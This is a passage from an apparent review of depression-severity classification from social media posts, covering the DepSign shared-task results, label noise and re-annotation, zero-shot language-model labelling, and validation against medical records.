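| Macro recall | 0.540 | Weighted F1 |
| Macro precision | 0.565 | Weighted recall |
| Macro-F1 | 0.584 | Weighted precision |

The printed headings are mathematically impossible. Each label's F1 is a harmonic mean, so it can't be larger than the ordinary mean of that label's precision and recall. If we average this over the three labels, we get

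macro-F1 ≤ (macro precision + macro recall) / 2

With the printed headings, the right-hand side is (0.565 + 0.540) / 2, or about 0.55, which is less than 0.584.

The recall columns confirm that the headings are mixed up. Weighted recall is the sum of each label's recall multiplied by that label's share of the posts. It always equals accuracy, because the label sizes cancel and leave the number of correct answers divided by the number of posts. But in all 31 rows, the column that equals the accuracy is headed "macro precision".

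The ranking also follows the column headed "weighted F1", although the organisers say they ranked teams by macro-F1. Another team's paper, *NLP_CHRISTINE@LT-EDI-2023* (Christodoulou, 2023), fits this reading. It reports eighth place with a macro-F1 of 0.42, while the organisers' table lists 0.420 under "weighted F1" and 0.513 under "macro-F1".

The 2022 results table has a similar fault. It gives the winners, Poświata and Perełkiewicz, a macro precision of 0.512 and a macro recall of 0.565, which are too low for a macro-F1 of 0.583. They report 0.586 and 0.591 in their own paper, but the table lists those figures for Beast, the team that came 15th. The winners' accuracy and macro-F1 are in the correct row, so the organisers may have sorted the other columns separately. For both years, the teams' own papers are the safer source.

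### Why scores fell in 2023

The 2023 test had 499 posts, of which 275 were labeled moderate, 136 not depressed and 88 severe. A classifier that always answered "moderate" would have been right 55.1% of the time. Only the winning team beat that figure, scoring 56.5% by getting seven more posts right. With so few posts, the margin of error on the winner's accuracy is about four percentage points in either direction.

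Garcia and colleagues had good reason to expect more. Their system was similar to the 2022 winner, with RoBERTa models that they had trained further on millions of Reddit comments, and its macro-F1 in cross-validation was 0.618. They had reached that score in small steps:

- Giving more weight to errors on the rarer labels raised it from 0.608 to 0.613.
- The further training on Reddit comments raised it to 0.616.
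- Keeping the beginning and end of long posts, instead of only the beginning, raised it to 0.618.

These gains add up to one point, and the score then fell by almost fifteen points on the official test. After the competition, Garcia and colleagues found that a different way of averaging their models would have scored 0.4915, but they could only find this out once they had the test labels.

The team in third place had an even larger drop. In *Cordyceps@LT-EDI*, Ninalga (2023) used *self-training*, in which a first model labels many new posts and a second model learns from those labels. Ninalga kept the 30,000 posts that best fitted each label according to the first model, trained the second model on these 90,000, and then fine-tuned it on the annotators' labels. Self-training raised macro-F1 from 0.578 to 0.741 on the development posts but lowered it from 0.440 to 0.431 on the test posts.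 The ordinary models that Ninalga tried also did worse on the test posts, scoring 0.39 to 0.44, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 on the development posts.

A different mix of labels doesn't explain the fall. Severe posts made up 18% of the 2023 test but only 7% of the development set, which would change the accuracy of most systems. But macro recall, which averages the recall for each label, doesn't depend on the mix, and it also fell, from 0.591 for the 2022 winner to 0.473 (under the corrected heading) for the 2023 winner.

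More likely, the new posts were harder or the annotators labelled them differently. The organisers refer readers to the original guidelines and give no agreement score for the new labels, so it's hard to tell which. Either way, a classifier in use would have to handle new posts, and the 2023 result suggests that a good score on one batch may not carry over to the next.

Duplicate posts probably did not inflate the 2022 score by much. The organisers reused the earlier data in 2023. The 2023 training set has 7,201 posts, the same number that Poświata and Perełkiewicz counted after removing duplicates within the 2022 training and development sets, and the 2023 development set matches the 2022 test set in size and label counts. Garcia and colleagues found only 210 duplicates in these two 2023 sets combined, so few of the 3,245 test posts in 2022 can have had an exact copy in the training data.

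Ninalga's experiment also hints at what the models learn from the "severe" label. Of the 30,000 posts that the first model rated most clearly severe, about 37% came from r/adhd, a forum about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Ninalga points out that ADHD and depression often occur together and share symptoms. Another possible reason is the annotation rule that a post mentioning more than one disorder is severe. A model trained on DepSign may have learned to treat a second diagnosis as a sign of severe depression, and people on an ADHD forum often mention one.

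### Language models that haven't been trained on the labels

Large language models can label a post from a written instruction, without fine-tuning. Chen tested three of them in September 2026 on 706 posts from DepSign's 2022 test set, 50 of which were labelled severe. The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a local computer.

Chen compared several ways of getting a label:

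- **Direct:** the model answers with one word.
- **Reasoning first:** the model discusses which symptoms the post shows and then chooses a label. This is known as chain-of-thought prompting.
- **Counting symptoms:** the model marks which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms are present, and a fixed rule turns the number into a label.

For the third method, the table shows results with cutoffs that Chen fitted to 600 labelled posts. The kappa is the quadratic weighted version.

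| Model | Method | Weighted kappa | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Severe posts missed (of 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Direct | 0.162 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 13 |
| | Reasoning first | 0.112 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 10 |
| | Counting symptoms | 0.264 | 0.433 | 0.674 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Direct | 0.109 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 9 |
| | Reasoning first | 0.228 | 0.341 | 0.344 | 16 |
| | Counting symptoms | 0.203 | 0.391 | 0.660 | 49 |
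| Claude Sonnet 5 | Direct | 0.151 | 0.236 | 0.288 | 17 |
| | Reasoning first | 0.220 | 0.339 | 0.364 | 19 |
| | Counting symptoms | 0.192 | 0.384 | 0.535 | 36 |
| Always "moderate" | | 0 | 0.267 | 0.669 | 50 |

Agreement with the annotators was low, ranging from 0.11 to 0.26. The highest macro-F1 in the table is 0.433, compared with 0.583 for the 2022 winner, which was trained on thousands of DepSign labels. The 2022 score is for the full test set, but Chen's sample has nearly the same mix of labels, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

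Trained classifiers also did better than directly prompted language models on another set of severity labels. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) compared methods on HelaDepDet, a dataset with four levels from minimum to severe. The best method, a simple classifier trained on summaries that a language model had written, reached 58% accuracy. Asking the language model for the level directly was much less accurate.

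### Overprediction and missed severe posts

When the models answered directly, their main error was rating posts as too severe. On DepSign and DepSeverity, the other dataset in the study, they rated between 47% and 77% of posts as more severe than the annotators did. Reasoning before answering helped the two larger models, but they still rated 54% of DepSign posts too high.

In an extreme case, Qwen labelled 444 of the 706 posts "severe" when it answered directly. It caught 37 of the 50 severe posts, but only 8% of its "severe" labels were correct, compared with 7% if it had picked posts at random. Its low number of missed posts in the table therefore does not show that it identifies severe posts well.

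Much of the disagreement between the models and the annotators comes from where the models set the cutoffs between severity levels. Chen used the 600 labelled posts to find the best way to convert each model's labels into the annotators' labels. For DeepSeek's direct answers, the best conversion changed "severe" to "moderate" and "moderate" to "not depressed". This raised its weighted kappa from 0.109 to 0.246, but the system then never answered "severe", so it missed all 50 severe posts.

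Counting symptoms involved a similar trade-off. It raised DeepSeek's weighted kappa from 0.109 with direct answers to 0.203, but it also raised the number of severe posts missed from 9 to 49 out of 50. The score could improve because severe posts are so rare. With counting, DeepSeek correctly labelled about 415 of the 472 moderate posts, compared with about 66 with direct answers. Those gains, about 349 posts, outweighed the 40 additional missed severe posts because weighted kappa has no special penalty for errors on the severe label, which matters most in screening.

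On both datasets, Chen switched all three models from direct answers to reasoning first, and then from reasoning first to counting. The share of severe posts they missed rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen on DepSign, where reasoning made it label even more posts "severe".

But better agreement doesn't always mean missing that many severe posts. With reasoning first, DeepSeek had a slightly higher kappa than with counting and missed 16 severe posts instead of 49. In another test, Chen asked the models to go through the nine symptoms and then choose the label themselves, and they missed between 13 and 19 severe posts. When Chen ignored their labels and counted the symptoms in the same answers, with the cutoff at the five that a diagnosis requires, the number missed rose to between 37 and 44, which was most of the severe posts. The increase came from the counting, since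 the lists of symptoms were the same.

Changing the questionnaire helped only a little. When Chen repeated the count with the 21 items of the BDI-II and fitted new cutoffs, the models still missed 38 to 46 severe posts. With the cutoff at five items, they missed 26 to 30, which was still more than when they reasoned first.

A model may not give the same post the same label twice. When Chen repeated the reasoning-first test on DepSeverity with DeepSeek and Claude, using identical instructions, 15% to 19% of the labels changed, though the weighted kappa moved by only about 0.02. The overall score can therefore stay stable while results for individuals change. Counting symptoms gave much more consistent results, with 3% to 4% of labels changing.

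Current language models may do better than these results suggest. Chen turned off extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason at length before it answers, because hidden reasoning would have spoiled the comparison between answering directly and reasoning first. Chen's appears to be the only published test of 2026 models on DepSign, so it is unknown how the strongest models would do with extended thinking.

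More reasoning might not help much with these labels, because Chen's instructions named the three levels but left out the annotators' rules. A fine-tuned classifier could learn from examples that a second disorder or an old suicide attempt was enough for "severe", but a model given only the instructions had no access to that rule. Adding the rules to the instructions would be an easy way to test how much of the gap comes from leaving them out.

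## How much of the error comes from the labels?

The winning system of 2022 disagreed with DepSign's labels on about a third of the test posts. Its score counts every disagreement as the system's mistake, but in some cases the label is wrong, and in others the post is too vague for any label to be right. These cases affect training and testing differently, depending on their cause.

### Slips, misunderstandings and posts nobody can judge

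Some wrong labels are random slips, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or reads too quickly and misses the sentence that matters. DepSeverity, the Reddit dataset with four severity levels, probably contains one, because Chen found the same text in it twice, once with the lowest label and once with "severe". Since these slips are random, a second annotator will rarely make the same one on the same post.

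Other errors occur when annotators misunderstand a symptom. An annotator who thinks "loss of interest" covers any kind of dissatisfaction will wrongly mark it in many posts. A second annotator with the same vague instructions may well make the same mistake, so the two can agree closely and both be wrong.

Some posts don't contain enough information for anyone to label them. "I can't do this any more" might be about an exam or about staying alive. Psychiatrists have this problem even with case notes, which contain much more information. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read case notes section by section and chose whether to diagnose, ask for more information or abstain. They disagreed mostly about whether a note contained enough information, but when at least one of them diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did in 92.4% of cases.

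DepSign's annotators had no label for "impossible to tell". In *WPG-MoE* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), annotators had such a label when they sorted 360 depressed users by the kind of evidence in their posts. It was the final label for 26 users (7%), even though the annotators could read a selection of each user's posts instead of just one.

Disagreement between annotators doesn't by itself show whether any of them made an error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason, from variation, where people have valid reasons for choosing different labels. To separate the two, annotators explained every label and later judged whether each explanation was valid. DepSign has labels without explanations, so nobody can apply this method to it afterwards.

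### Noise in training and noise in testing

Random mistakes in the training labels often do little damage. Suppose annotators label 95 of 100 similar posts "moderate" and mistakenly label the other five "severe". A classifier trained to match these labels still does best by answering "moderate" for all 100, so it can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Random mistakes can do more damage when a label is rare. DepSign's original training set had only 403 distinct severe posts, so a few dozen mislabelled ones could noticeably change what a classifier associates with "severe".

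Systematic label errors do more harm in training than random ones, because a classifier learns a consistent mistake as if it were a real pattern. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only makes the classifier better at reproducing the mistake.

In testing, even random slips matter. If the label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, and a larger test set doesn't help because it has the same proportion of wrong labels. The effect is greatest for rare classes. Take 100 posts with roughly the mix of DepSign's 2022 test set, and suppose the annotators make only one kind of mistake, labelling 5% of the moderate posts "severe":

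| True level | Posts | Labelled "not" | Labelled "moderate" | Labelled "severe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not depressed | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 67 | 0 | 63.65 | 3.35 |
| Severe | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 26 | 63.65 | 10.35 |

About a third of the "severe" labels are now wrong (3.35 / 10.35, or 32%). A perfect classifier would label exactly the seven truly severe posts "severe". Measured against these labels, its recall for "severe" would be 7 / 10.35, or 68%, so it would appear to miss about a third of the severe posts despite making no mistakes. Its accuracy would be 97% and its macro-F1 0.93.

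Labelling moderate posts "severe" does so much damage because moderate posts are nearly ten times as common as severe ones. Labelling 5% of the severe posts "moderate" would move only 0.35 posts and barely affect the moderate class.

Systematic errors can also make a score too high. If the same annotators label the training and test posts, a classifier can learn their mistakes and then be marked correct for repeating them. For example, a classifier that treats any past suicide attempt as severe depression will do well on DepSign, because its labeling guidelines contain that rule.

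### How many slips could be left in DepSign?

We can estimate this from the annotators' 82.8% agreement. Suppose that each annotator makes a slip on a share *e* of the posts, independently of the other, and that either wrong label is equally likely. They then agree when both are right or when both happen to choose the same wrong label:

(1 − e)² + e²/2 = 0.828

This gives an *e* of about 9%. But DepSign includes only posts on which the two annotators agreed, and they would have chosen the same wrong label on 0.5% of those. Even if two errors on the same post always produced the same wrong label, the share would be only about 1%.

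Double labelling removes nearly all random slips, so slips can't explain much of the gap between the winner's 65.8% accuracy and 100%. If the labels cause a large part of that gap, something must have affected both annotators in the same way, such as an unclear rule or an ambiguous post. Random slips in DepSign would not reach the 5% in the example above, but errors from a vague definition of "severe" easily could.

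### The PRIMATE re-annotation

A 2024 re-annotation of the PRIMATE dataset shows that annotators can agree closely while sharing a misunderstanding. The dataset contains 2,003 posts from the forum r/depression_help. Five crowd workers marked whether each post answered each of the nine PHQ-9 questions, and mental health professionals checked quality by an unspecified method. The workers' reported agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 at first and 0.85 after the professionals became involved.

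In *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024) trained six language models on these labels. The models' F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.91 for low mood but only 0.54 to 0.64 for loss of interest or pleasure, one of the two core symptoms of depression. Larger models did no better than the smallest one, which made the researchers suspect the labels.

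Sirts, who was also a practising clinical psychology intern, then read 170 posts and relabelled them for loss of interest at two levels. The symptom was "mentioned" if the post referred to it without showing how long or how strongly the person had felt it, and "answerable" if there was clear evidence. A post by someone who has no drive and probably wouldn't enjoy success counts as "mentioned". A post by someone who used to escape into YouTube for hours and no longer enjoys even that counts as "answerable", because it shows that they have lost an interest.

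The original labels agreed with these judgements hardly better than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.09 for "mentioned" and 0.03 for "answerable". The published accuracy, precision and recall imply approximately these counts:

| | Posts with loss of interest (of 170) | Of these, also marked in PRIMATE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRIMATE's labels | 80 | |
| Sirts: at least mentioned | 38 | 22 |
| Sirts: clear evidence | 12 | 7 |

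Most of the errors were false positives. Milintsevich and colleagues noticed that many of the wrongly marked posts better fitted "inner tension", an item from another depression scale. This suggests that the crowd workers had misunderstood the symptom, since random mistakes wouldn't so often fit the same related one. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was also describing somebody else's symptoms.

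The smallest model matched Sirts's "mentioned" labels slightly better than PRIMATE's own labels did (F1 of 0.42 versus 0.37). This fits the idea that training averages out some random errors, although the difference is small. Both scores are poor, as we would expect if most errors were systematic.

Loss of interest is hard to define, and only one person re-annotated the posts, so we don't know whether a second clinician would have agreed with her. The researchers also chose posts on which the smallest model had got at least one of the nine symptoms wrong, which probably made disagreement more common than in a random sample. But this selection kept 170 of the 200 posts in the validation set, and even if Sirts had agreed with PRIMATE's labels on all of the other 30, the kappa for "mentioned" would have stayed below 0.3.

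### Deleted posts in DepSign

Chen looked for problems in DepSign without relabelling it and found that 1,502 of its 16,632 posts, or 9%, contain a tag showing that someone had removed or deleted text. Half of these posts have 11 words or fewer. The annotators labelled 57% of the tagged posts "not depressed", compared with 25% of the other posts. By these figures, nearly a fifth of the "not depressed" labels in DepSign belong to posts with missing text.

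These labels arguably follow the guidelines, which count one or two lines on an irrelevant topic as "not depressed". But they are worthless as evidence about the author, since the missing text could have been a suicide note or a question about vitamins. They also let a classifier gain accuracy by learning that very short posts are usually labelled "not depressed".

These posts also raised the scores of the language models that Chen tested. When Chen removed the 53 posts with such tags from the sample of 706, weighted kappa fell for every model and method. It fell by 0.02 to 0.03 for direct answers and by 0.05 to 0.07 for counting symptoms, which had scored only 0.19 to 0.26 before the removal. The drop was probably larger for counting because a post without text has no symptoms to count, so the rule labels it "not depressed".

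### What do DepSeverity's labels measure?

A more basic problem with DepSeverity is that its posts come from Dreaddit, an older stress dataset whose forums cover topics such as anxiety, relationships and homelessness rather than depression. *Automated Multi-Label Annotation for Mental Health Illnesses Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that DepSeverity began with two labels and later expanded to four. The paper also reports that DepSeverity's creators considered at least ten posts from a user necessary to predict severity reliably, yet each label applies to a single post.

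Researchers still treat four-level labels of this kind as clinical. *DepressionX* (2025), for example, aims to estimate severity "in accordance with clinical depression standards" and takes each post's label as the ground truth.

Chen tested how well a simple classifier could predict DepSeverity's labels from information already in Dreaddit. The table shows the classifier's weighted kappa on 706 test posts and, for comparison, the scores of language models that read the posts.

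| Information used | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Source forum only | 0.196 |
| Dreaddit's stress label only | 0.259 |
| Forum, stress label, votes and number of comments | 0.333 |
| The same, plus post length, sentiment and word counts | 0.404 |
| Language models answering directly | 0.219–0.299 |
| Language models reasoning first | 0.340–0.504 |

A classifier that never processed the text therefore matched the labels better than three language models that read it and answered directly. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it learned from DepSeverity's labels and the language models didn't. The stress label is also a human judgement of the text, and since stress and depression often occur together, it should predict depression somewhat. The forum's predictive value is harder to justify. Forums about anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder supplied 34 of the 56 severe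 posts in the test set, and only three of the 56 mention self-harm. "Severe" in DepSeverity may often mean severe distress of some other kind.

### Can a human reader reproduce the labels?

Chen also labelled about 100 posts from each dataset, without seeing the original labels or any model's output. The labels followed a rubric based on the nine DSM symptoms and the BDI-II's severity bands. Chen isn't a clinician but had worked with clinicians for more than five years.

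On DepSign, Chen's weighted kappa with the original labels was 0.416 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.57). On the same posts, the two larger language models scored 0.395 and 0.368 when they reasoned before answering. Both scored higher than their 0.22 to 0.23 on the full sample, probably because Chen chose posts with a more even mix of labels.

On DepSeverity, Chen scored 0.199 and the best model scored 0.485. Chen judged that 13 of 25 posts labelled "severe" had no depressive content. Merging the four levels into three raised Chen's score to at most 0.244, so the larger number of labels explains little of the difference.

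Chen applied clinical criteria to DepSign without knowing the annotators' rules and agreed with their labels well above chance, so the labels can't be mostly noise. But agreement was still modest, and the result can't show how much of the disagreement comes from wrong labels, how much from Chen's errors and how much from the difference between clinical criteria and the annotators' rules.

DepSeverity's labels may follow something other than clinical criteria, since models can predict them and a reader using those criteria mostly can't. Chen also mentions noise and a mismatch with the original annotators' rubric as possible explanations. Random noise alone is unlikely, because it would have lowered the models' scores too. A mismatch is harder to rule out because the original guidelines aren't available. The single reader also had no clinical training and may have misjudged many posts. Having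 a few clinicians relabel the same 100 posts could settle much of this.

### Would clinicians produce better labels?

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on suicide risk. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), one psychiatrist labelled 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch using a written four-level rubric. Two other psychiatrists, with no training in the rubric, then applied it to 20 of the posts. Weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.938 to 0.957, and no two raters differed by more than one level on any post.

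This is far better than anything in depression labelling, but 20 posts are very few, and all three psychiatrists worked in the same hospital department. The collection also included extra posts from the ends of the scale, which are probably easier to agree on. The rubric may explain much of the agreement, because it covers fairly concrete things, such as whether the author is considering a method or has written a goodbye note, and these are easier to find in a post than "not feeling immersed".

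Clinical training alone doesn't guarantee agreement on labels. Three clinical psychologists from different organisations labelled posts for *ReDepress*, and their Fleiss' kappa for memory bias was only 0.18 for full agreement. The figure for majority agreement was 0.98, but this means little because at least two of three raters always agree on a yes-or-no label.

Another option is adjudication, in which a further expert reviews the labels and decides the difficult cases. The psychologist who labelled ReDSM5 did this, discarding any of three earlier clinical experts' labels that seemed wrong. This should catch many slips and misunderstandings, but the software highlighted the earlier labels while the psychologist read, which could have influenced the decisions.

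Adjudication can't add information that a post lacks. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of psychological computing, warns that adjudication and majority votes impose a single label on uncertain cases, so models learn to predict one interpretation that may not exist. Letting the adjudicator answer "cannot tell" would avoid forcing a label on these cases.

Asking users to fill in a questionnaire avoids annotators' guesswork, but the labels are still noisy. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, a language model compared users' PHQ-9 scores with their conversations and found direct contradictions in 10.1% of transcripts overall and 33.3% among people with minimal scores. About 7% of users had given the same answer to every question. Some of the contradictions may be the language model's mistakes, and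 others may reflect real changes in symptoms, since people filled in the PHQ-9 before a week of conversations.

The questionnaire and the text sometimes differ because they cover different things. *DepressLLM* (2025) had two psychiatrists review cases where a model's assessment of a person's story contradicted their PHQ-9 score. The psychiatrists often agreed with the model, and in one case they suggested that the score reflected symptoms unrelated to mood. In another case, the text contained too little information to assess mood.

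### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of forcing annotators to agree, researchers can train a classifier on their disagreement. If three of five annotators choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", the *soft label* is 0.6 moderate and 0.4 severe. Training then minimises

loss = −(0.6 × log p(moderate) + 0.4 × log p(severe))

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to each label. This loss is smallest when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the classifier learns that the post is borderline. With a majority vote, training would push the probability of "moderate" towards 1.

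Soft labels have helped on at least one other task that depends on interpretation, finding arguments with unstated parts. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), recall on the class that annotators disagreed about most was 0.608 with majority votes and 0.706 with soft labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the annotators' disagreement in the labels.

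DepSign's creators kept only posts whose two labels agreed, so nobody can learn from the disagreements unless they publish the original pairs of labels.

Some researchers keep only the clearest posts. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 3,132 tweets with label confidence scores above 0.95, from an initial set of 40,191. This is reasonable for studying how models reason, but accuracy measured on the easiest 8% of tweets is a poor guide to accuracy on the rest.

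Ordinal losses look similar to soft labels but work differently. *AttentionDep* (2025) turns each severity label into a set of probabilities that shrink with distance from the label. A typical formula is

target for a level = e^(−β × its distance from the label) / (sum of the same term over all levels)

With three levels and β = 2, a post labelled "moderate" gets a target of about 0.79 for "moderate" and 0.11 for each neighbour. Every moderate post gets these same targets, however easily the annotators agreed on its label. The loss usefully reflects that "severe" is further from "not depressed" than from "moderate", but it does not account for which labels are doubtful.

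Taking the order of the labels into account also doesn't ensure that a classifier finds the severe posts. Chen trained an ordinal model to predict DepSeverity's labels from the nine symptoms, and it reached a weighted kappa of about 0.16. Giving the rarer labels more weight raised this to between 0.42 and 0.45. The reweighted model missed 14 to 26 of the 56 severe posts, while the fitted symptom count missed 43 to 49.

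### Correcting the labels

Researchers can also search for suspicious labels and fix them. Li and colleagues did this for SWDD, a Chinese dataset in which a flag shows whether each depressed user has disclosed their depression. They compared the flag with the posts and manually checked the mismatches. Of 2,277 users without the flag, 399 (17.5%) had disclosed their depression, for example by writing about a recent diagnosis. They removed the flag from only 16 of the 1,434 users who had it (1.1%). Missing flags were much more common than wrong ones, so a method that assumes random noise would have handled these errors badly.

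Such searches find errors only in the places where people look. Of the 1,434 flagged users, Li and colleagues removed the flag only from those whose posts had no words about depression, anxiety, medication or treatment. Someone who had written only about a friend's depression would have kept the flag.

Checking only the posts that a model gets "wrong" can also make the model look better than it is. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 examples on which language models had disagreed with the annotators, and found that many of the labels were wrong. Counting these in the models' favour would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. But the paper calls that conclusion premature, because nobody had checked the examples on which the model and the annotators agreed, and both could be wrong there. A fair audit needs a random sample that includes posts the model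 seems to get right.

### Labels from language models

Language models can label posts far more cheaply than people can, and training on these *pseudo-labels* has improved some classifiers. In *BanglishDepYT*, Roy, Sharif and Islam (2026) had a small language model label Bengali YouTube comments, and its labels agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.611. Adding 66,851 pseudo-labelled comments to the training data raised a classifier's AUC from 0.850 to 0.873. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random depressed example above a random non-depressed one.

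Pseudo-labels also reduced error in the study of AI mental health conversations. With each severity band counted equally, the average error in predicted PHQ-9 scores fell from 4.67 to 4.49 points with pseudo-labels from a stronger language model, and to 4.26 when the researchers added pseudo-labels from their own models. Giving more weight to the rarer scores, without any pseudo-labels, produced an error of 4.31, so much of the gain probably came from a better balance between high and low scores.

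Language models make systematic errors, which a classifier trained on their labels can copy. Shao and colleagues found that models tend to label a tweet "depressed" if it contains a word like "depression" and not depressed if it doesn't. In their sample, 27% of the depressed tweets contained no such word. The annotators had felt sure about these tweets, so ambiguous labels are unlikely to be the main explanation for the models' errors.

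Keeping only the labels on which several models agree is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the models can make the same mistakes. If two annotators each get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, both will be wrong on the same post 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if their errors are identical, even though they then agree on every post. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models share errors, and that the overlap is larger between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. *ADAPTS* (2026) found shared errors in a task close to depression screening, the rating of clinical interviews, where every model it tested overrated insomnia and anxiety.

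Models can also disagree widely while sharing errors. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 automated raters, and applied each to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Reversing the letters of the answer options, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

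Lin also made every rater flag the same number of people, so that raters could differ only in whom they flagged. Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two raters then disagreed on an average of 18% of people, while a rater disagreed with people's own PHQ-8 scores (the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts) on an average of 24%. The raters therefore agreed more with each other than with the questionnaire, which suggests that they made some of the same errors. They judged interviews rather than posts, and many of the models were small, but larger ones also varied widely in how many people they flagged.

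A small number of human labels can reduce some of this error. When Lin used 40 people's questionnaire scores to reset each rater's cutoff, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Human labels are even more important for testing. Roy and colleagues tested their classifier on human labels, and the study of AI conversations used real PHQ-9 scores, so their improvements can't simply come from agreement between models. If a language model had labelled the test data as well, every mistake it shared with the classifier would have counted as correct.

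## Do posts show whether their author is clinically depressed?

Posts contain some information about whether their author is depressed, but much less than the best scores in the field suggest. When researchers check a model against medical records or questionnaires instead of labels taken from the posts, its accuracy usually falls to between fair and barely better than chance. One reason is that people don't post most of what a clinician needs to know.

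### What a post leaves out

If someone posted "Haven't slept, can't eat, can't face anyone," a clinician would want to know how long this had been going on, since a depressive episode lasts at least two weeks. They would ask whether the writer was still managing to work and look after themselves, and would look for other explanations, such as a new baby, a thyroid problem, a recent death or a change of medication. They might also have to ask who the post is about, because people quote song lyrics and, like some of the writers in PRIMATE, describe other people's symptoms.

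The writer also doesn't mention guilt, poor concentration or thoughts of death. On the PHQ-9, they would have to answer a question about each, and "not at all" would be much stronger evidence that a symptom is absent than leaving it out of a post.

A small calculation shows how weak. Suppose that 30% of users have insomnia, that those who have it mention it in 5% of their posts, and that nobody else mentions it. After one post without any mention of sleep, the chance that the author has insomnia is

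(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) = 29%

so the post has told us almost nothing. After 50 such posts, the chance would fall to about 3% if each post were independent. But some people never discuss their sleep in public. If that is true of half of those with insomnia, the chance after 50 posts is still 19%. A long posting history therefore helps less than it seems to, unless we know what the person is willing to write about.

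Researchers often treat a symptom with no label as absent, because they need some answer to score a system against. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* evaluates a system on 2,529 sentences from BDI-Sen, a dataset whose annotators did not check every sentence for every BDI-II symptom. The evaluation counts unmarked symptoms as absent, so the system loses marks if it correctly finds a symptom that nobody checked.

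How a screening tool treats unmentioned symptoms can also change who gets flagged. Lin used 880 automated raters to score interviews, not posts. When Lin told language models to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent, the median share of people flagged as depressed fell by 27 percentage points.

### Evidence from medical records

Despite these gaps, there is decent evidence that posts carry some signal of depression. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues asked patients at an American emergency department to share their Facebook posts and medical records. They found 114 patients with a recorded diagnosis of depression who had written at least 500 words on Facebook before it first appeared. They compared each of them with five patients without one, using only posts written before the date of the diagnosis. After one exclusion, the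 sample was 683 patients.

The model used the frequency of words, two-word phrases and 200 topics. Its AUC was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Age, sex and race alone gave an AUC of 0.57, so including language improved the prediction.

Posts written closer to the diagnosis predicted depression better. For the 307 patients who had posted in every period studied, 56 of them depressed, posts from the last six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, while posts from three to nine months before it gave only 0.62. Later papers sometimes confuse this sample with the full one. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025), for example, gives 0.72 as the result for all 683 patients, which was actually 0.69. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, which is about 0.08 in either direction with 56 depressed patients.

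Eichstaedt and colleagues write that their model is about as accurate as screening questionnaires, but the comparison favors the model. The questionnaire figures come from a study of 1,551 older adults that compared questionnaires with insurance claims, so detecting depression that no doctor had recorded counted as an error. Against semi-structured interviews, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 each, and a curve through that single point already has an AUC of 0.85. Missing diagnoses may have lowered the Facebook model's score too, but only a test against interviews could show by how much.

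The records are a weak reference standard for other reasons. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that a diagnostic code could come from a patient's own account of past depression, without any assessment or current symptoms. One of the topics most closely associated with a later diagnosis contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Physical illness can cause depression, but people who often see doctors also have more chances to get a diagnosis recorded. The researchers also left out 76 possible comparison patients who had related diagnoses or took antidepressants without a depression code. Excluding them was a sensible way to get clean groups, but a screening tool would have to classify people like them.

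*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019), a later paper with more patients, reported a slightly lower figure. Merchant, Asch and colleagues tried to predict 21 kinds of medical condition for 999 patients, 149 of whom had a diagnosis of depression, and the AUC for depression was 0.64. Both papers come from the same hospital project and report the same 949,530 Facebook posts, so the later one isn't an independent replication.

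Merchant and colleagues report, for comparison, that body-mass index predicted diabetes in their patients with an AUC of 0.64. A doctor wouldn't diagnose diabetes from weight and height, but might reasonably use them to decide whom to test. On this evidence, Facebook language is about as informative about depression as body-mass index is about diabetes.

### Twitter users who filled in questionnaires

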